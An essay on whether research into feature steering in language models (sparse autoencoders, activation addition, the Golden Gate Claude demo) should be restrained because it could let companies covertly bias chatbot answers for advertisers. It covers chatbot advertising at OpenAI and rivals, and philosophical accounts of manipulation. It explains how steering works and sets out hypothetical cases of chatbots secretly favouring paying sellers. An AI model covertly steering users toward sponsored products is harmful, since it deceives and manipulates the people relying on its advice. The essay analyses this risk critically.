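# Whether research on steerable features in AI models should be restrained because it could enable covert commercial influence

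## How features are found in a language model and turned up

Feature steering is a technique for changing what a large language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs. It comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their output. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that go with recognisable concepts (a bridge, flattery, a bug in a program) and strengthen or weaken them. They mostly do this to understand models and make them safer. But a company that runs a chatbot could in principle use the same technique to favour a seller who pays for it, and a person asking the chatbot for advice would see only the advice. Some people argue that researchers should restrain the work because of this risk. A common reply is that nobody will be able to expose this kind of hidden influence without the research. Both positions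 depend on what the technique can do and who can use it.

### Activations and directions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers before passing them on. The list at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) worked partly with GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 whose activations each contain 1,600 numbers.

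Trying to work out what each number in such a list stands for mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers began by studying neurons, the individual units of a network, and found that one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

Combinations of numbers work better. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 1,600 numbers is likewise a point or an arrow, but in a space with too many dimensions to draw. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions for combining the numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as such directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic evidence, which is older than today's chatbots. Subtracting the list for "women" from the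 list for "men" gives a result close to "king" minus "queen", and the direction these two results share corresponds to gender.

On this view, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept, and a vector is longer when its concept is more prominent in the text. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a picture of a cat lies far along the directions for furriness and pointy ears. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites theoretical work arguing that training a model to predict the next token pushes it towards such representations. The hypothesis is less settled than its constant use suggests. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of claims that differ over when two representations count as the same. Steering needs only a modest claim from this family, that for many concepts,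 pushing an activation along some direction has a predictable effect.

A second idea, which researchers call superposition, is that a model can represent far more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. On a sheet of paper, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number that are nearly perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition also makes the directions hard to find, because nothing in the list of numbers marks where one concept ends and another begins.

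### Two ways to find a direction

The first tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied an SAE to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They trained the SAE on activations recorded from the middle of the model as it processed ordinary text.

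An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a level for every feature, with anything negative set to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those levels:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f₁ is the level of the first feature, d₁ is its direction, b is a constant list of numbers, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training penalises both the gap between h and ĥ and the total of the levels. With only the first penalty, the SAE could use every feature a little on every token. The second penalty discourages this, so the SAE learns directions that let it describe each activation with only a few features.

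Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. The model may therefore have a direction for a product or brand even if an SAE has no feature for it.

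The SAE numbers its features but doesn't name them, so people name each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For one feature in the largest SAE, nearly all of those texts referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. In every language the team tried, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. To find features related to a particular concept, someone can run one or two texts about it through the model and see which features become active.

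The other usual method does not use an SAE. Researchers feed the model texts that have some property and texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. This roughly cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves a direction for the property. Turner and colleagues showed that a single pair of words can be enough. They subtracted a model's activation for "Hate" from its activation for "Love" and added the result while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". Without the addition, the continuation was an insult. With it, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A direction for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, brought wedding words into more than 90% of the model's continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

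The two methods can also be combined. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares texts that show a behaviour with neutral texts, picks the SAE features whose levels differ most between the two sets, and builds one direction from them.

Which method steers better seems to depend on the case. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked and built a difference direction for each from a handful of example texts. The difference direction did about as well as the feature for two concepts, but only the feature steered usefully for the other five. Choosing the concepts this way favoured features, and the team acknowledged that the difference method might match or beat them with more examples. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that the difference direction was better at making Gemma 2, an open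 model from Google, answer in JSON (a standard data format) without asking it to. It succeeded 97.56% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best single feature.

Templeton and colleagues thought the main benefit of features was discovery, since an SAE finds concepts that nobody thought to look for. That matters a great deal to a researcher looking for unknown problems in a model, but probably less to a company that wants to promote a particular product and already knows what it is looking for.

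### Turning a feature up

Once somebody has a direction, steering is a single addition:

h' = h + αd

The activation before the change is h, the feature's direction is d, the steering strength is α, and h' is what the rest of the model receives. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, suppose h = (1, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The reading of how far h lies along d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Steering with α = 5 adds 5 × d = (3, 4) to h, so h' = (4, 6) and the new reading is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. The reading rises by exactly 5 because d has length 1. A negative α would lower it.

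The toy model also shows that turning up one feature can change others whose directions are not perpendicular to d. The reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d, stays at −0.4, but the reading for a concept along (1, 0) would rise from 1 to 4 as a side effect. A real model has many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a small push leaves most other concepts roughly unchanged, while a very large one disturbs many of them.

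A variant fixes the feature at a set level instead of adding a set amount. Researchers call this clamping. If the target is c and the current level is r, the addition becomes

h' = h + (c − r)d

With a target of 10, the activation (1, 2) needs a push of 7.8, while the activation (6, 8) is already at 10 and needs none. Clamping pushes each token by whatever amount brings it to the target, whereas plain addition pushes every token by the same amount. In an SAE, the encoder computes r using its own learned weights, so r is not exactly the simple product used here.

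To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the activation at every token into the part the SAE could rebuild and the leftover error. They changed the feature's level in the rebuilt part, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. They usually had to set features well outside the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting results, and suspected this was because related features normally rise together, while they were moving only one. Most of their settings lay between −10 and 10 times the feature's highest recorded level. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely. Xie also saw repetition when using constant addition on smaller models, and got better results by shrinking α as the answer went on. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used a case study on social bias to examine how fine the control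 can be.

### Golden Gate Claude

Feature steering became widely known through a playful public demonstration. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, the same week the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, on its website. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

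Anthropic stressed that it had neither instructed the model to play a part nor retrained it. It kept one feature at a high value while the model ran, and the stored model was unchanged.

The demo stayed up for 24 hours, and its model, which dates from March 2024, is now old by the standards of the field. The demo established a fairly narrow point, that a feature found by an SAE could dominate a commercial chatbot's answers in live conversation with the public. The influence was obvious, since the bridge kept appearing in answers where it was irrelevant. Still, people worried about advertising tend to notice the toll recommendation, because there the steering changed advice about spending money.

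### Reading and writing

Researchers can read a feature or write to it. Reading means measuring the feature's level while the model works, to find out what the model is representing, and it leaves the model's answer unchanged. Writing means changing the level to make the model produce something else. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model and modifying it as separate goals for the field.

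A feature that tracks a concept (reading) may not change the model's output as expected when it is adjusted (writing), and Templeton and colleagues tested the two separately. In the reading tests, one feature became active on a misspelt variable name in Python code and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also became active on division by zero. These results showed only that the feature's activity accompanies errors in code. In the writing tests, they clamped the feature to three times its maximum while the model processed a correct program, and the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative level on a faulty program, the model printed the result the program would have given without the fault.

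Here the two matched, but they don't always. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites recent findings that the features easiest to interpret are not always the ones that steer well. In Xie's experiments, steering with three features whose labels concerned JSON produced valid JSON 43.9%, 25.61% and 0% of the time. Two features whose labels concerned matters like audio and punctuation produced lower-case text more than 90% of the time. A label summarizes the texts that activate a feature, and a language model often writes it. It is at best a guess about what the feature will do when someone turns it up.

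Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name fitted its strong activations very well but its weaker ones less well, some of which belonged to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is a problem for anyone using the feature as a detector, because a detector sensitive enough to respond to weak activations will often be triggered by unrelated text. It need not be a problem for steering, which pushes the feature to the high levels where its name fits.

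Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature for deception does not show that a model deceives, since a model has to represent lying in order to discuss it. Similarly, even if a feature has been correctly identified as representing a brand, a high level on it shows only that the brand figures in what the model is processing, as it will whenever a user asks about that brand. It does not show whether anyone is promoting it.

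### Who can do this, and what else shapes an answer

Both reading and writing require access to the activations while the model computes. The company that runs a model has this access, and so does anyone who holds a copy of its weights, the stored numbers that training produced. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware has it. Xie's experiments ran on two gaming graphics cards, with SAEs that other researchers had already trained and released. A chatbot user can only send and receive text, and cannot inspect or change the activations. A business that rents a model from its developer usually cannot either, unless the developer offers steering as a service. Steering does not change the weights, so comparing the stored model before and after would not reveal it.

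Feature steering is one of several ways to shape what a chatbot writes. Turner and colleagues sort these methods by whether they intervene on the prompt, the weights, the activations or the step at which the model picks its words. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, the business that runs the chatbot, gives the model and that the user normally does not see. Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the weights by running the model through additional examples. Token steering directly raises the probability of chosen words as the model picks its next word, without using features. Retrieved documents are texts, such as web pages or product listings, that software looks up in response to a question and gives to the model along with the question. Outsiders, including the sellers, may have written these documents.

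## The argument for restraint and the commercial motive behind it

A company that runs its own chatbot can change the model's activations without any user seeing it happen. The argument for restraint adds a commercial motive to that fact and concludes that researchers should stop making the control better. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. Research on features gives whoever runs a model fine control over its answers.
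2. Companies with a commercial motive hold that control.
3. Some of them will use it covertly to favour sellers who pay, and this wrongs their users.
4. Less of this would happen if researchers restrained the work.
5. What restraint would prevent outweighs what it would lose.
6. So researchers should restrain the work.

This argument is a reconstruction, so no single advocate should be held to every step. People discussing AI safety online raise a related worry about values and news rather than selling. They worry that someone who can reliably steer a model towards one set of values can also use it to mass-produce fake news with a consistent slant, or make it leave out whatever would give readers a neutral view. The worry in step 3 is the same, except that a hotel chain does the steering instead of a propagandist.

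Steps 1 and 2 describe the present, so evidence can settle them. Step 3 combines a forecast about companies with a moral judgement about users. People tend to accept step 4 without noticing. Showing that a company could promote a hotel chain by turning up a feature doesn't establish step 4, because the company may have an easier way to do the same thing, such as adding a line to the system prompt. If so, restraining feature research would leave the user no better off.

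Step 5 needs a comparison of sizes. Let H₁ be the harm from covert commercial influence if the research continues, and H₀ the harm if it stopped everywhere. Let r be the share of the gap between them that a realistic restraint would close, and B the value of everything else the research would have brought, such as safer models. Restraint comes out ahead when

r × (H₁ − H₀) > B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users would suffer 100 units of harm with the research and 90 without it, because companies would mostly fall back on other methods. A restraint that half the field ignored might close half the gap, preventing 5 of the 100 units. In practice r is surely below 1, since researchers have already published the basic methods and released trained SAEs for open models. H₁ could also be smaller than H₀, if the research helps outsiders expose more hidden influence than it helps companies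 create. The left-hand side would then be negative, and the case for restraint would fail even if B were zero.

The answer may depend on the kind of restraint. Delaying a paper by six months does little harm, but a company that wants the method only has to wait. Stopping the research entirely would prevent more misuse, but it would also stop much of the safety work.

### Blame for foreseeable misuse

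A second version of the argument omits steps 4 and 5. Under this version, a researcher who can foresee that companies will misuse a method shares the blame when they do, even if somebody else would have developed the method anyway. The philosopher John Forge defended a broad view of this kind in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), arguing that scientists are responsible for outcomes they foresaw or should have foreseen, as well as those they intended.

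The argument for restraint is attractive because it rules out the familiar excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. A getaway driver can't clear himself by pointing out that the gang had another driver on call, and it's hard to see why a scientist should be able to.

But the driver knows about the robbery. A researcher who publishes a better way to train SAEs knows only that someone may someday misuse it, as does someone who publishes a better statistical test. If knowing that were enough for blame, almost all general-purpose research would be blameworthy. This defense is much weaker for a researcher who finds brand features for an advertising department, or who works out how to promote a product without users noticing.

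For the research to cause this harm, a company must also decide to deceive its users. Most people would put most of the blame on the company, but its guilt doesn't by itself clear everyone who supplied it, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

Probably the strongest reply is that a person can be responsible for a bad outcome without having acted wrongly. A surgeon is responsible for the scar, but the operation is right because of its benefit, which the surgeon also foresaw. Similarly, if a researcher must answer for foreseeable misuse, then the foreseeable gains in safety also count, as does the hidden advertising that nobody will catch if the researcher abandons the work. That brings back the weighing of harms and benefits in step 5, which this version of the argument was meant to avoid. A defender could refuse to weigh anything and say that nobody may contribute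 to deception, whatever the benefits. But if that rule covered contributions this indirect, it would forbid most work on language models, since almost any improvement in how well a model writes also makes it more useful for selling.

An individual's reasons for refusing work also don't necessarily justify restricting a whole field. Someone might reasonably decline a job at a company that sells ads because they don't want a part in it, but that gives funders and journals no reason to stop everyone else. The responsibility version of the argument seems to support a duty of care that grows as the work gets closer to the misuse, which is much less than restraining feature research in general.

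Both versions of the argument depend on the commercial motive. If no company that controlled a model had a reason to favour sellers, the misuse would be neither likely nor foreseeable.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and it launched them in February.

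Money explains most of the change. Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing* put OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 at roughly $15 billion, up from $9 billion the year before. ChatGPT then had about 910 million weekly users, and around 95% of them paid nothing. In June, Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, told reporters that around 20% of the questions people ask ChatGPT have direct commercial intent, according to AdExchanger's *At Its First-Ever Cannes*. A small bias in the answers to those questions would be worth a lot to sellers.

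OpenAI published its advertising rules before it sold any ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles. The one relevant to covert influence is "answer independence", a promise that ads do not influence answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. OpenAI planned to test ads below answers, for adults in the United States on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. It ruled out ads near topics such as health and politics, and promised always to offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads.

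In October 2026 two of the company's engineering leads described how the system picks an ad. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of someone who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might write "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two. The system retrieves ads that match the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best ones in an auction. It may also show no ad. Advertisers see totals such as clicks and spending, but not the queries.

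The orchestrator is supposed to check whether an ad would be useful to the user before considering what the advertiser would pay, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The auction is close to a second-price auction, where the winner pays about what the runner-up bid, so advertisers have little reason to bid less than an ad is worth to them. The highest bid can still lose to an ad that OpenAI judges more relevant.

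According to this account, the orchestrator runs separately from the process that generates the answer. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ads, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" (Axios, *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, May 2026).

Outsiders can check some of this. *How ChatGPT serves ads*, a technical blog post, captured the data that ChatGPT sent to the phones of users who had agreed to take part. The labelled ads arrived in the same stream as the model's words but as separate units, each with its own type, advertiser name and link. One account received six different ads in six conversations on different topics, including an offer of Chinese food delivery during a conversation about visiting Beijing. The capture can't show whether anything influenced the answer itself, because a sentence that someone had paid to bias would look like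 any other text.

### How big the business is and how well the ads sell

Counts of ChatGPT's advertisers differ widely. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October 2026, says that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the figure for late August at 20,000. OpenAI's total includes every advertiser that ever tried the platform. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites a New Street Research estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. Firms that track ads from outside find far fewer. For August, Adthena counted 6,333 brands across the United States, Australia, the UK and the EU, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*, while Sensor Tower found a little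 over 1,400 advertisers. The trackers presumably see only a sample. Despite these differences, all of these firms report growth.

Revenue is growing too, though more slowly than OpenAI hoped. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. The company's target for 2026 was around $2.5 billion, an average of more than $200 million a month over the full year. It has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion within four years.

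Ad buyers don't seem very impressed so far. In Modern Retail's *Why ChatGPT ads won't likely impact holiday sales in a major way*, Terence Einhorn of Measured, which works with OpenAI to measure how well the ads perform, said that "generally the results have been pretty bad". He put the cost of a click at around six times Google's, and thought most of the resulting sales were to people who would have bought anyway. OpenAI has better examples, including an online shop whose sales from its ads were three times what it spent on them over 28 days. But OpenAI chose that example, and the ratio of sales to spending doesn't show how many customers would have bought without the ad.

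Weak advertising results might reduce the commercial motive, since advertisers pay little for ads that don't sell. But they might also increase it. Einhorn pointed out that shoppers on other platforms have learned to spot sponsored products and ignore them. Shoppers couldn't do that as easily with a recommendation inside the answer, which would give a company well short of its revenue target a strong reason to consider using them.

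### From a box below the answer into the conversation

OpenAI's ads have already become less visually distinct from the conversation. According to AdExchanger's report on the expansion, they first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. Within months, OpenAI had removed the box and moved the label to the side, while saying that people shouldn't have to guess what is an ad.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI also turned on by default a setting that lets its system rewrite an ad's headline and description to fit the conversation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. Advertisers can opt out, but those who stay in don't approve each version. In September, OpenAI had started testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad. It announced the test in *Reimagining advertising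 with AI*, and also says it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

The hardest case may be "dots", OpenAI's always-on assistant, which suggests things without being asked and can buy them. An ad below an answer makes little sense when the assistant does the choosing, so sellers would want to influence its choices. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company is concentrating on the unpaid experience first and doesn't use information from a user's dot to target ads. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted there, is fairly confident that ads aimed at AI agents will start appearing in 2027 or later.

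None of this is covert commercial influence, because in each case OpenAI tells the user, even if only with a faint label, that somebody has paid. To bias the answer itself, OpenAI would have to break a promise it has published and repeated for most of a year. The changes to the ads' design are only modest evidence that it will, though they do show that the company keeps adjusting the design, which it hasn't promised to leave alone.

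### Anthropic, Google and the rest

OpenAI's rivals have made different choices. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose researchers built Golden Gate Claude, promised to keep Claude free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for.

Anthropic's reasons amount to an argument for step 3. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, whereas one funded by ads would also have to consider whether this is a chance to sell something. If paid influence affected the answer, the user might be unable to tell. Anthropic adds that even separate ads would reward a company for keeping people talking, and that advertising incentives have tended to expand in past ad-supported products once revenue targets depended on them.

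Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so the promise costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. It also leaves itself room to change course, saying only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the decision. Even so, the case is a difficulty for step 2, because the company behind the best-known demonstration of feature steering has, for now, given up the motive to sell with it. Other companies can still have both the motive and the control, since Anthropic published its methods and any company that runs its own model can apply them.

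Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It does show them in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. Microsoft has put ads in Copilot, Amazon has them in its shopping assistant Rufus, and the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with them in 2024. Companies that run AI assistants therefore commonly have a motive to favour sellers. In most of these cases, the known ads are visible.

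### Whether the fear of losing trust is enough

In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist co-author expect the first ads to lead to a future in which AI companies profit by manipulating their users for advertisers. They question whether an airline recommended by an assistant is really the best choice or is paying for every mention. A chatbot can also address a person's particular doubts, which a list of search results can't. They cite a December 2023 review of 121 randomized trials, which found AI models about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the finding probably understates what a chatbot can do now. However, the review provides little evidence on whether a hidden bias towards one brand changes what people buy.

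However, the essay suggests a different conclusion about restraint from the one in step 6. It says the problem is the priorities of the companies that own the technology, not the technology itself. It proposes rules on data, publicly run AI models, and limits on how companies advertise, including disclosure of paid endorsements. Someone could accept the whole warning and still see no reason to restrain research on features.

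The companies have two answers. The first is that ads pay for access. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetization, argues that the company's mission requires an ad business because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. This is a fair defence of labelled ads but not of hidden ones, since a free service can carry ads that people can see.

The other answer is that cheating would be bad for business. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Shomair ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last, and says OpenAI turns down some of its partners' requests. There is a little evidence that people care. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 a day in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. But a Super Bowl commercial might well increase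 downloads whatever its message, so the rise can't show how many people chose Claude to avoid ads.

Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* is sceptical, noting that platforms have made this sort of pledge before. Facebook settled with American regulators over its privacy promises in 2011. A quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to the article, people will judge OpenAI by what it does when its revenue target becomes harder to hit.

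The trust argument also has a hole in it that matters more for covert influence than for any other kind. Users can only punish what they find out about. If G is the extra profit from secretly favouring sellers, p the chance of exposure and L the loss that would follow (departing users, plus penalties where disclosure law applies), a company that cares only about money gains by cheating when

G > p × L

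If exposure of covert influence cost a company $10 billion (an invented figure), a 20% chance of exposure would mean an expected cost of $2 billion, twice the yearly rate at which ChatGPT's ads were earning in August. A 1% chance would mean an expected cost of only $100 million, making covert influence much more tempting. Users' suspicions are a poor substitute for detection, because a company gains less from honesty if users suspect it anyway. Schneier's essay mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that its answers already contain paid placements.

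Secrecy is also hard to maintain, which raises p. A company that sells hidden influence has to tell buyers what they are buying, and tens of thousands of advertisers are unlikely to keep quiet. The company would be safer selling to a few large clients, or tilting answers towards purchases on which it already earns a commission. In the second case no seller would need to know, although employees still would.

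OpenAI's published principles and press accounts of its ad system describe queries, scores and auctions. They give no sign that anyone adjusts the answering model's activations for a seller, although a design for selling feature steering has been proposed. These accounts cover only one company's visible ads, and a company that secretly steered features for sellers would have no reason to disclose it, so the lack of any description is weak evidence that it isn't happening. The motive in step 2 is real and growing, and any company that runs its own model has the access needed to steer its features. Step 3, the claim that some of these companies will do so covertly, is still a forecast.

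## When commercial influence is covert and when it is manipulation

Step 3 of the argument for restraint claims that when a company's chatbot secretly favours paying sellers, the user doesn't know about it and the company wrongs them. The usual reason given for calling this a wrong is that hidden selling is manipulation. Covert influence and manipulation are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A company can hide a payment that has no effect on a customer's judgement, and a customer can know exactly what a salesman is doing and still be manipulated.

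### What counts as a change in the answer

Covert commercial influence occurs when someone makes a model answer differently than it otherwise would, for a seller's benefit and without the user's knowledge.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a formula for the difference. They argue that an ad in a chatbot need not occupy a slot on the page, because a company can intervene in the process that generates the answer. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the intervention. Then

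influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends x, or that the user picks it, when the company intervenes. The second is the same probability when the company doesn't intervene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel chain appears in 12% of answers about a weekend in Lisbon when nobody pays, and in 30% when the chain pays. The influence is 18 percentage points. Someone who sees the chain in a single answer can't tell whether the payment caused the mention, since 12 of every 30 such answers would have named the chain anyway.

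Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers: a company can change which product the answer names, how it frames a whole category, which next step it suggests, or what the user comes to prefer over months of use. In their example of framing, a chatbot answers a question about tiredness by talking about vitamin deficiencies instead of habits because supplement makers have paid. A suspicious reader can find the brand name in a first-tier answer, but framing leaves no particular sentence to label as sponsored. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that evidence of companies already shaping long-term preferences this way is thin.

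The formula doesn't measure whether the user is worse off. Qiu and Mei accept that people short of time may benefit when a chatbot brings up a relevant product. Step 3 can't show that the influence wrongs anyone without an account of what manipulation is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so philosophers disagree about what else the definition needs.

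In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) add secrecy to the conditions for manipulation. Their troubling cases include advertisements that target vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The victim may lose money, but the three researchers think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves.

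Manipulation often happens in the open, which is a problem for the view that it must be covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm and guilt among the typical tactics, and a parent's guilt trip can work on a grown child who has seen it many times. A defender of the view can reply that only the way the influence works has to be hidden, and that the child still feels the guilt as a response to the situation when the parent has manufactured it. On this reply, a child who sees through the guilt trip completely and gives in just to make it stop is being pressured rather than manipulated. This saves the view, but it means denying that some people who are commonly seen as manipulators are manipulating anyone.

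Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, doesn't require secrecy. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should follow what the person has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Because this definition depends on what the influencer is trying to do, a shopkeeper who sincerely believes in a useless vitamin is only mistaken, while one who frightens customers into buying it, knowing the fear is groundless, is manipulating them.

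A hard case for Noggle is a manipulator who uses only good reasons. Suppose a mattress salesman doesn't care whether the mattress suits the customer. He notices that this customer responds to test results, so he shows him real ones, but he would have lied if lying had worked better. The customer's beliefs fit the evidence, yet many people would say that the salesman manipulated him. Noggle can answer that the salesman has a bad character but did nothing bad to this customer, who heard the truth. He can also say that a salesman who selects facts by their effect will usually leave out unfavorable ones, and then the customer's overall belief doesn't fit the full evidence. This second answer seems right for most real selling, including anything a chatbot is likely to do.

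In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can't be defined as hidden influence, because it is sometimes overt. He calls it careless influence, meaning that the manipulator chooses a method that will produce the effect he wants, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. The mattress salesman is a manipulator by this definition. Klenk later dropped the word "carelessness" because it made readers picture someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" instead.

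Klenk's view seems to count too much as manipulation. A shop that plays pleasant music and a politician who wears a good suit both choose a method for its effect, and so does nearly every advertiser. Someone who holds the view can accept this and say that manipulation is often trivial, and that how wrong it is depends on the stakes and on what the other person was relying on. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that step 3 can't rest on the word "manipulation" alone. The argument also has to explain why this manipulation is a serious wrong. People don't go to a shop for its music, but they do ask an adviser in order to get good reasons, so the wrong is fairly easy to explain in the adviser's case.

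### Testing the accounts on paid answers

The table applies the definition of covert commercial influence and the three accounts to five cases. Several of the entries are arguable.

| Case | Covert commercial influence? | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as falling short of ideals | Manipulation as indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad below the answer | No | No, if the user sees the label | Only if the ad misleads | Often |
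| A paid, unlabelled brand that truly is the best choice | Yes, if the payment changed the answer | Probably | Arguably | Yes, if a worse brand could have bought the same treatment |
| A paid change of tone with no false statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A general notice that "answers may be influenced by sponsors" | Yes, for each answer that a sponsor changed | Partly | Depends on the answer | Yes |
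| A brand the model favours from training, with nobody paying | No | No | No | Possibly |

OpenAI sells labelled ads in ChatGPT and promises to keep them apart from answers. An ad like this leaves the answer unchanged and the user knows that somebody paid for the ad, so it isn't covert. It can still manipulate, because its claims can be unfair even when a label discloses the payment.

Cases where the paying brand is the best choice for the user are harder to classify. Suppose a mattress company pays, the chatbot recommends its mattress, and no other mattress would have suited the user as well. If the chatbot would have recommended that mattress anyway, the payment changed nothing, but there is still an undisclosed conflict of interest. If the chatbot would otherwise have recommended a rival, the influence was covert, even though the user benefited.

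The user in that second version is more confident than the recommendation warrants, even though the belief is true and so nothing seems to have gone wrong on Noggle's account. If two brands are equally likely to be the better one, and an honest chatbot names the better one 90% of the time, a user should be 90% confident in brand A when the chatbot names it. A chatbot paid to name A whatever the facts provides no information, so the user should stay at 50%. But a user who thinks the paid chatbot is honest will be 90% confident. If the company knows it is profiting from this mistake, there is a good case that it manipulates even the user who gets the right mattress. That user was lucky, because the chatbot would also recommend A to someone whose best choice is brand B.

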